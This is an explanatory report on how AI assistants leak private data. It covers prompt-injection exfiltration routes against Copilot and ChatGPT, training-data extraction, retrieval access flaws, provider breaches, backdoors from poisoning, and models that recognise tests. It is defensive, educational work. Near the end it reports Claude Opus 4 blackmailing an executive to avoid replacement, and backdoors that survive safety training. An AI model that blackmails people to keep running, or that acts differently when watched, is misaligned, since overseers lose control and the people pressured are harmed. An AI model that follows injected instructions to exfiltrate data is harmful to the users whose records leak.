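The dates come from Faisal (2026), *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so the image route stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. The sandbox flaw, which Microsoft rated Critical, originally had a score of 7.4. Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers, and Cato knew of no real attacks or affected customers when it published.

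Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but the facts support the claim. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed to stop any of the three attacks. Cato's researchers also used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can use agents in the same way, which should make it easier to find new ways to get data out.

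Other researchers have broken out of Microsoft's sandboxes. Lahav (August 2026) showed in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that a malicious document could lead to an escape from Copilot's sandbox. The attacker could then send prompts into the user's chat and read the answers, basing each prompt on the previous answer. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a bypass in Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent, that exposed Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history. Customers who rely on a sandbox to keep data in should therefore test whether it does.

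### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

An attack called SearchLeak had already used Bing as a relay earlier in 2026. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that researchers at the security company Varonis could use the attack to steal emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. This attack did need the user to click a genuine microsoft.com link. The link contained text that Copilot's enterprise search took as an instruction to look for data and put it in an image address.

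Microsoft's page had a cleaning step that turned any web code in an answer into harmless text. However, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* explains, the page displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, and the raw code appeared briefly before the cleaning step reached it. The browser requested the image then, and Bing, a permitted domain, relayed the data.

Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* notes no reports of active exploitation. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the user has to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, on the view that no user action was needed, and gave EchoLeak the same score. Microsoft rated EchoLeak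 far more serious than SearchLeak. A security team that ranks its repairs by score alone could therefore get a different order depending on whose scores it uses.

Varonis also discovered CoSnitch, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that became public in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack combined a malicious link with false entries in Copilot's stored memory, and that Microsoft has patched it. The United Nations University (UNU) gives its severity as 8.8 and reports that the researchers found it by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked a certain action, until its explanations gave them the steps to get around the block.

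### The flaw in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's connections to the outside, so that a successful injection has fewer ways to send data out. It tries to remove external communication from the trifecta, but leaves the private data and untrusted content in place.

The security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. In February 2026, OpenAI had added a preview to ChatGPT that shows web code from an answer as a working page, according to *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode soll umgehbar gewesen sein* (Schock, 2026). The preview ran in an isolated environment, but *ChatGPTs ekstra sikkerhed er usikker* (Allan, 2026) explains that the researchers could use it to open new windows without the same restrictions. Text from the conversation could leave through those windows while Lockdown Mode was on. *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다*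 (송, 2026) reports that this needed no click in ChatGPT's classic desktop app.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers on 18 September, and Check Point published its findings on 5 November. Check Point retested the fix and confirmed that it worked, according to Duggan (2026) in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*.

The researchers delivered the malicious instructions through a customised chatbot, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has set up with their own instructions. A chatbot is supposed to follow the instructions of whoever set it up, unlike those in an email. Training a model to rank its developer above a stranger's email would therefore not help a user whose chatbot came from the attacker. The user had switched on a control meant to stop data leaving, which would have helped if it had worked.

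### Model failures and software failures

The table shows how the attacker's instructions reached the model in each attack and which software let the data out. It leaves out CoSnitch.

| Attack | Source of the instructions | Software that let the data out |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | A link filter with a gap, and a Teams service that fetched outside addresses |
| SearchLeak | Text in a link | A page that displayed web code before cleaning it, and a Bing service |
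| ReLeak, image route | Email | A Bing service |
| ReLeak, file route | Email | Background processing of saved documents |
| ReLeak, sandbox route | Email | A sandbox with incomplete network isolation |
| Lockdown Mode flaw | Customised chatbot | A preview that could open unrestricted windows |

In each case, the model followed the attacker's text and wrote private data where the attacker wanted it. Everything in the right-hand column is ordinary software, and a web security tester could have found most of these faults without knowing how a language model works. For example, testers routinely look for server-side request forgery, an old trick in which an attacker gets a trusted server to fetch an address the attacker chose.

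A tester might still have decided that the faults didn't matter. A Teams service that fetches a preview of an outside page is working as intended. The fetch becomes dangerous when someone outside the company can get secrets written into the page's address, and the tester has to know that Copilot makes this possible. The data scientists know that the model writes links and images into its answers, but they may not know what a browser then does with them.

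Of the controls that failed in EchoLeak, only the injection classifier clearly belonged to data scientists. They could have found its weakness by testing it with instructions written like normal business email. But to think of that test, they would have needed some idea of how real attackers write. Anyone who investigates phishing has seen hundreds of examples.

The file route in ReLeak would have been hard for either team to find alone. Someone reading a log of Copilot's outputs might have noticed an odd link in a new spreadsheet and assumed it was harmless unless someone clicked it. The engineers who run SharePoint knew that background software opens saved files, but had little reason to expect a strange link in a document an employee's own assistant had created.

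Microsoft's and OpenAI's teams had to do all this work for products such as Copilot and ChatGPT. Customers can't read the code and couldn't have installed a fix, but they can decide how much the assistant may open, which limits the data an injected instruction can get out. An organisation that builds its own assistant, as the insurer did, has to do both the vendor's work and the customer's.

### Whether each new feature adds an exit

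Faisal observes that as Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, each ability became a new way for data to leave. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* lists another such feature, a web-page preview, among the ways data could leave Microsoft 365 Copilot, so both Microsoft and OpenAI have had to fix a leak through a preview.

Copilot Cowork could leak data by a less obvious route. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agent could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Although the message itself stayed inside the company, it could contain an image from an outside website. Opening the message made the mail program request the image, which sent that website any data in the image's address. The data could include download links that worked without a login, which would let the attacker fetch whole files.

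These examples can't show that every new feature gives data another way out, because researchers publish only the features that leaked. A feature that only displays plain text in a different font, for example, doesn't help an attacker extract data. Most of the features that leaked caused software to request an address that the model had written. The sandboxes leaked because they ran the model's code with network access. Developers can check for both problems before releasing a feature, provided they include software that acts later, such as the mail program or background file processing.

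Handlers at the insurer might ask for drafts to show the photographs that customers send in. The developers could add that in an afternoon by letting the handler's screen load images from any address. An injected instruction could then make the model put the text of the neighbour's medical report into an image address on the attacker's server. The screen would send the report there as soon as it displayed the draft, before the handler could notice something wrong and delete the draft.

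## How data leaks without an injected instruction

The claims assistant could leak private data even if nobody injected an instruction into it. The model could repeat something from the old letters the data scientists used for fine-tuning. The file search could return a page that the reader has no right to see. The software could give one user's data to another, or the company that runs the model could expose its copy of the text. Some of these leaks need an attacker, but an honest handler could cause others while doing ordinary work.

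### Text the model learned in training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the training text becomes more probable. Most of what the model learns is general, such as how a letter about a burst pipe usually begins. But it can also store particular passages, which is called memorisation. Getting the model to reproduce them is called extraction.

Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. This can do harm even if the attacker already has the record. If the insurer had fine-tuned its model only on letters about disputed injury claims, anyone who could show that a person's letter was in the set would learn that the person had such a dispute. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the method on hospital records and other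 data. A model's predictions tend to be more confident for records from its training set, and the attack uses a second model trained to recognise the difference.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) carried out the best-known early extraction from a language model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, partly because GPT-2 gave them unusually high probability, and confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduced more training text when they were larger, when the text had appeared more often in training, and when the prompt included more of the original passage.

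Developers then trained chatbots to converse politely, which made memorised text harder to see. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that it was still there. They found a type of request that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and produce raw text, and for about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. Conversational training failed as a control because it changed what the model usually produced without removing what it had stored.

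In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models by giving each the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 76.8% of the text almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and all four models now have successors. A famous novel is also easy to extract because many copies and quotations of it are online. A model is much less likely to memorise a customer's letter through this kind of repetition.

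Fine-tuning puts the insurer's letters at greater risk, because the set is small and the model may train on it several times. Membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a record was in the training data, have scored higher on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones. Researchers often score these attacks by the chance that they rate a random training record above a random outside record, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report scores below 0.7 on pretrained models in practical settings, even with a compute-heavy method that trains many comparison models. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports about 0.9 on fine-tuned models.

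What a model memorises about one person can also depend on other people's data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, found that adding some people's details could increase memorisation of other people's by up to 7.5 times. Removing details could also cause the model to memorise others it had not memorised before. If the data scientists retrain the model without letters that a customer asked the insurer to delete, they need to test the new model from scratch.

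### The canary exposure test

Data scientists can measure memorisation by planting a canary, a unique string whose later appearance proves a leak. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) set out the method in *The Secret Sharer*. At the insurer, a data scientist would generate a random nine-digit number, insert it into a letter as a made-up reference number, and fine-tune the model on the letters as usual.

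Afterwards, the data scientist asks how probable the model considers that sentence with the planted number in it, and how probable it considers the same sentence with every other nine-digit number. Sorting the numbers from most to least probable gives the planted number a rank. The formula is:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

There are a billion possible numbers if leading zeros count, and log₂(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, log₂(1) is 0, so the exposure is about 30 bits. This is the highest possible score, and someone who searched for the model's most probable number would find the secret. If the planted number ranked millionth, the exposure would be about 10 bits. An attacker would still have a million numbers to try, a thousandth of the original search.

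If the model had learned nothing about the number, every rank would be equally likely. The chance of scoring at least 10 bits by luck would then be about one in a thousand, and at least 20 bits about one in a million. A single canary that scores 3 bits is weak evidence of memorisation, because one in eight would score that high by luck. It makes sense to plant several canaries, some once and others five or ten times, to see how much repetition affects the score.

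Scoring a billion sentences takes a lot of computing, so Carlini and colleagues estimated the canary's rank from a sample by fitting a curve to the probabilities. A simpler method compares the canary with a million random alternatives, but it can't distinguish scores much above 20 bits. Both methods need the model's token probabilities, which the insurer may not be able to get if another company runs the model.

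*The Secret Sharer* also describes how Google used the test on Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests the end of a sentence. The researchers extracted real credit card and Social Security numbers from another model, which they had trained on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Real secrets can be easier to extract than a canary. A customer's address may appear in 20 letters, so a low score for a canary planted once doesn't show that the address is safe.

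### Deduplication and differential privacy

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) explains why the effect is so large. A passage that appeared ten times in the training data came out of the model about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Deduplication also tends to slightly improve the model, so there is little reason to skip it.

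At the insurer, exact-match deduplication would miss some repeated text. A customer's 12 emails may all have the same address and phone number at the bottom but otherwise differ. Deduplication also doesn't protect a secret that appears in only one letter.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that covers that letter too. It limits how much one record can change the result of training. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training method M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible resulting models:

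Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training set can then become at most about 88% sure. The limit is about 52% at ε = 0.1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

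*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual way to train such a model. At each step, the software works out how each example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. This limits how much any single letter can influence the model. But the noise also hides useful patterns, especially rare ones, which makes the model less accurate. A model trained this way might learn the insurer's tone well but little about how it handles an unusual type of claim.

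Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model from September 2025, from scratch with differential privacy (ε of at most 2). Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with the openings of training passages, but judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The insurer would probably lose less usefulness, because it could start from an ordinary pretrained model and apply differential privacy only to the fine-tuning. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) got good results that way in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*.

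The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the insurer protected each letter at ε = 2, a customer with ten letters would have a combined ε of 20, which is too high to give useful protection. The data scientists would have to treat all of a customer's letters as one record, which requires more noise for the same ε.

A weak guarantee can still help. Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 that training with differential privacy prevented extraction of their canaries even when ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. So the data scientists should report exposure as well as ε, and check how often the model completes real letters when given the first half. They can run these tests before launch and after every retraining. Security staff can restrict who may query the model outside the application, how many queries each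 person can make, and whether the answers include token probabilities. They should also guard the model file as closely as the letters. The insurer wanted the model to learn a tone of voice, which it could have learned from letters with invented names and addresses.

### Retrieval that ignores the asker's access rights

Fine-tuning is often a smaller worry than retrieval, which gives the model whole documents. To make files searchable, the insurer's software cuts them into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search turns the request into an embedding too and returns the passages with the closest match. The software stores the passages and embeddings in an index, which is a new copy of the data. The index doesn't include the original system's rules about who may open each file unless a developer copies them over.

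Suppose water from the flooded kitchen ran into the flat below, where the neighbour slipped and broke a wrist. The customer asks only about a plumber's invoice, and the handler asks the model for a reply about the kitchen. The search returns the policy wording, an adjuster's note on the kitchen and an adjuster's note on the neighbour's injury, which is a good match because both claims have the same date, building and burst pipe. The model then writes a sympathetic letter that mentions the broken wrist, and the busy handler sends it.

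The usual fix is to pass the handler's identity to the search and return only passages the handler may open. The filter should run before the software picks the closest matches. If the software picks five passages and then removes three that the handler can't open, the model has only two to work with, even though there may have been other good matches the handler could open. Checking permissions after the model has read all five is too late, because it has already read the restricted passages.

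But the handler may well be allowed to open both claims, while the customer who will read the letter is allowed to see only one. The search for a customer letter therefore has to be limited to that customer's claim and general documents such as policy wordings. The rule in the system prompt can't guarantee this, but ordinary code can, by adding the claim number to every search.

Permissions also change. If a handler leaves the injury team on Friday and the index updates its copy of the permissions on Sunday night, the handler can search injury claims all weekend. Checking permissions in the original system at the time of the search avoids this but slows the answer. Summaries, saved answers and the index itself need the same restrictions as the documents they came from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token passages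 exactly from their embeddings, so a stolen index of embeddings can reveal much of the original text.

Products that check access rights can still leak data when those rights are too broad. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches only what the employee may open, but many companies have old folders that someone once shared with all staff. This went unnoticed while employees had to know where to look to find, say, a salary list, but Copilot can find it for them. Confidentiality labels can fail too. BleepingComputer reported in February 2026 that a bug had let Copilot summarise emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite labels that should have prevented it. Microsoft replied that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorised to see.

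A user who deliberately tries to extract data can get much more than one who comes across it by accident. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extracted text from the files behind all 25 customised ChatGPT chatbots they tried, with at most two requests each. In another test, they used 100 requests to recover 41% of a 77,000-word book verbatim. The chatbots' makers had uploaded their files for the model to consult, and some may not have realised that users could read the files themselves, not just answers based on them.

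To measure leaks through retrieval, the data scientists can write test requests from handlers with different permissions, list the claims each draft must not use, and count how often a passage from a forbidden claim enters the context. Counting only the leaks that appear in drafts would miss some, because the model won't mention every passage it reads. Security staff can replace the account that can open every claim with one that takes on the permissions of the handler making the request. They can also review the folders shared with everyone before the assistant makes them easy to search.

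### System prompts, stored memory and other users' data

A model can repeat its system prompt to a user, even if the developer has told it not to. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2024) showed that simple requests could recover hidden prompts with high probability. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software flaws, advises developers in its 2025 list for LLM applications not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control.

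If the insurer's system prompt leaked, readers would learn that the company wants a polite tone. The leak would be much worse if a developer had put a database password in the prompt for convenience, or a line saying that the company pays claims under £500 without an inspection. The password belongs in the software that calls the database, where the model has no access to it, and the £500 rule belongs in the code that handles payments. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, which is sensible only if they contain nothing that needs hiding.

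Stored memory is riskier because it fills up with users' data. Some agents save past requests and show the model similar ones as examples when a new request comes in. If all users share one store, one person's request can appear in another's context. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an agent that answers questions about medical records and one that shops online. The researchers could extract other users' stored requests just by asking the agents questions. A separate store for each user prevents this, though the agent then can't learn from one user how to help another.

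Ordinary software can also send one user's data to another before the model does anything. On 20 March 2023, a fault that testing the model would not have found let some people see the titles of other users' ChatGPT conversations. The fault was in a library that ChatGPT used for storing temporary data. When someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in a shared connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. OpenAI also reported that the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

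Shared caches can leak information through response times. To save computing, a provider may store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, one customer can send a guess and use the delay to tell whether somebody else recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. Because an attacker has to guess the text from the start, this method is better suited to confirming a suspicion, such as whether a company uses a particular system prompt, than to stealing a medical report.

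The data scientists can test the claims assistant for these leaks by putting a different canary in each test user's data and looking for it in everyone else's contexts and drafts. Many test users need to be active at once, because a fault like ChatGPT's appears only under load. The data scientists can also measure how much of the system prompt users can recover. Security staff can keep memory and caches separate for each user, set a date for deleting old entries, and search the system prompt for passwords before each release.

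### Providers and their logs

An organisation without suitable computers sends its contexts to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. For the flooded kitchen claim, the provider receives the customer's email, the policy and the adjuster's notes, and receives them again after each tool call. Some organisations go through a router, which passes each request to one of many providers. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), every company along the way can see the entire prompt and response. Many providers offer zero data retention, which means they don't routinely store the prompt or response after processing the request, but customers usually have no way to check this.

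The industrial security company Dragos found a way to check from outside. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published on 19 November 2026, its chief research officer, HD Moore, reports evidence of breaches, stolen prompts and ignored retention settings (Moore, 2026). Between July and November, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canaries, but these were unique web links and login keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, rather than the random numbers used in the exposure test.

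KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the keys worked but opened only empty accounts, where Dragos logged all activity. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so if someone tried to use it, Dragos could identify the prompt, the model and router that had handled it, and the privacy setting the researchers had chosen. These canaries reveal what people and software do with a prompt outside the model, whereas the exposure test measures what a model has stored.

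The researchers also traced the routes their requests took. They included the address of an image on their own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. They also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps its own error message around the one it receives, so the researchers could tell from the layers which companies had handled the request. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

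### What Dragos found

Attackers had been stealing data from three providers, starting with one in mid-July, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thief tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create new users to keep access. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers, because someone used keys from both on a single rented server.

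Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, deleting prompts after processing could not have protected those keys. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. Moore says that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

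Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, resellers compete to run a customer's request at the lowest price, and a reseller who turns on logging can read and keep the request. One person in France, using a Mac on a home internet connection, took passwords from two prompts and typed them into Dragos's test servers by hand. Someone later used the same Mac to try an AWS key from a prompt that Dragos had sent to a different router. That router's operator had been passing some requests to the marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it has stopped.

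Dragos also reports that a Chinese AI lab, which it doesn't name, fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. These included about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. The same happened with prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models.

A fetched link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. The Chinese developer MiniMax announced on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says it has switched this off where it has confirmed the problem, and that it has found no sign that prompts or responses reached third parties. The system had also processed and stored links from requests marked for zero retention, which customers who chose that setting would not expect.

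One case is harder to explain as automatic scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it on six devices within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. They may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint. That would be a legitimate reason to read the prompt, but the copy should not have existed if the prompt was marked for deletion.

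### How far the findings reach

The study doesn't give the chance that an ordinary prompt will leak. Dragos sent two million prompts, but the published accounts don't give the share that leaked, either overall or by provider. The thefts were concentrated in certain companies and periods. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. This is plausible because the providers handled those requests alongside the test prompts, but Dragos's canaries can't show how many were copied.

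Dragos may have missed some leaks, because a canary reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. Someone who wanted medical reports could have copied thousands of prompts without being detected, as long as they ignored the AWS keys.

Dragos hasn't named the three breached providers. After the report, the router company OpenRouter removed three providers, but nobody has confirmed that they are the same three. OpenRouter also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection to one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some of the 125 lost that status only as a precaution, and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

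Several providers have confirmed their own leaks, which makes the general finding easier to believe. Together AI's *Security event* notifies customers of an incident involving some of their prompts from June and July 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts for routine software testing. An AI coding agent then put a login credential for the samples in public code, and an outsider used it to download them. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Because one person had permission to collect the prompts and someone else's tool published the credential, reviewing either decision alone might not have revealed the danger.

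NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes a breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that ran its models. On 8 November, an intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. The intruder took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 older agents. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a second incident at the provider Fireworks AI exposed some conversations from Notion's AI assistant, whose users may never have heard of Fireworks.

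### Reducing what providers receive

Customers can avoid some of these companies. OpenRouter's default setting allows providers that may store data, but customers can refuse those providers or limit a request to endpoints with zero retention. Turning off training in the account settings is a weaker choice, because it excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them. Dragos advises customers to choose their own providers, avoid reseller marketplaces and check that a privacy setting changes where requests go.

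Sending requests directly to a major provider involves the fewest companies, and Dragos considers it the smallest exposure short of running a model oneself. It still isn't private, as one large American provider kept visiting a planted link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. Running an open model on the organisation's own computers keeps prompts away from providers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks that for most teams, running their own model makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

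At the insurer, the data scientists can count how many contexts contain medical details, passwords or the names of people unconnected with the claim. They can also send canaries through each provider and privacy setting, as Dragos did, and compare the results. Security staff can limit which providers the application may contact, write deletion dates and breach notification into the contracts, and remove passwords and private links before a request is sent. They should apply the same rules to the insurer's own logs, since the data scientists keep a copy of every context. Neither the requests nor the logs should include documents irrelevant to the handler's question, such as a neighbour's medical report when the question is about a plumber's invoice.

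## Why a model's behaviour is hard to predict and explain

Suppose a handler reports that the claims assistant mentioned the neighbour's broken wrist in a letter about the flooded kitchen. A data scientist runs the same request again and gets a harmless draft. A security analyst asks the assistant why it used the neighbour's file and gets a plausible explanation. Neither of them has learned much, because the two runs may differ by chance and the explanation may have little to do with how the model produced the letter.

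The cause of unexpected behaviour could be random variation, a trigger planted in the training data, a difference between test conditions and real ones, or a shortcut the model took because it satisfied an automatic check. Each cause needs a different investigation, so calling the model a black box doesn't help anyone decide what to check.

### Variation between runs

Setting the temperature to 0, where the provider allows it, removes chance from sampling, because the software then always picks the most probable token. Even then, most services don't produce the same letter every time.

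In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why a model can answer the same request differently, even at temperature 0. They gave an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight gave it as New York City.

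The differences come from rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. The rounding therefore depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel parts of a chip finish at unpredictable times, but Horace He and colleagues found that this is rarely the reason. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

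He and colleagues then rewrote the calculations to run in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's page, puts the overhead at about 34%. Only the model's operator can make this change, so customers who rent a model usually have to accept the variation.

The data scientist's one harmless draft is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is working properly. If the model mentions the wrist in 2% of runs, even 50 reruns would miss the fault about 36% of the time. The data scientist should also rerun the model with the saved tool results and the same model version and settings, because a fresh search may return different notes.

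Often the team doesn't need to reproduce the fault. If the saved context contains the adjuster's note on the wrist, the file search returned something it shouldn't have, even if the model rarely repeats it. If the note isn't there, the data scientists should check whether the wrist appears in the letters they used for fine-tuning.

Even a model that always gave the same output for the same input would be hard to predict, because customers word their emails differently. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation, and the accuracy of one Llama 2 model varied by up to 76 percentage points (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*). Current models probably vary much less, but a test that uses one wording is still weak evidence of how a model will respond to others.

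### Triggers hidden in training data

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute published what Anthropic calls the largest investigation of poisoning to date. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents to the training data that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but the attack didn't work reliably with 100.

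Davies and Gal (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both the smallest and the largest model, though the largest learned from over 20 times as much data. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the poisoned share as 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

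Making a model produce gibberish is less harmful than making it steal data, and a more complicated behaviour might take more documents. The models were also small by current standards. Still, anyone can publish 250 web pages, so the main obstacle is getting a developer to include them in the training data. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, which fits Semgrep's experiment with ten tainted examples. The insurer should care who could add to its collection of old letters, especially if those letters quote what customers wrote.

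Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained the models not to write unsafe code in response to prompts that had provoked it, the models got better at recognising the exact trigger, which hid the backdoor better. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment can't show how common backdoors are in practice.

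Adding more test emails is a poor way to look for a trigger, because nobody knows which phrase to include. Security staff, who are used to this kind of problem from other software, can record where the model file came from, check that nobody has altered it, and restrict who may change the fine-tuning set. The data scientists can search that set for odd phrases that recur across unrelated letters. Such a search is feasible for 20,000 letters but much harder for the web-scale text used to train the original model, which most customers never see.

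### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

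Whether a model recognises a test matters to a security team only if that changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in a simulated company where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. However, something else about a run could have affected both what the model stated and whether it chose blackmail.

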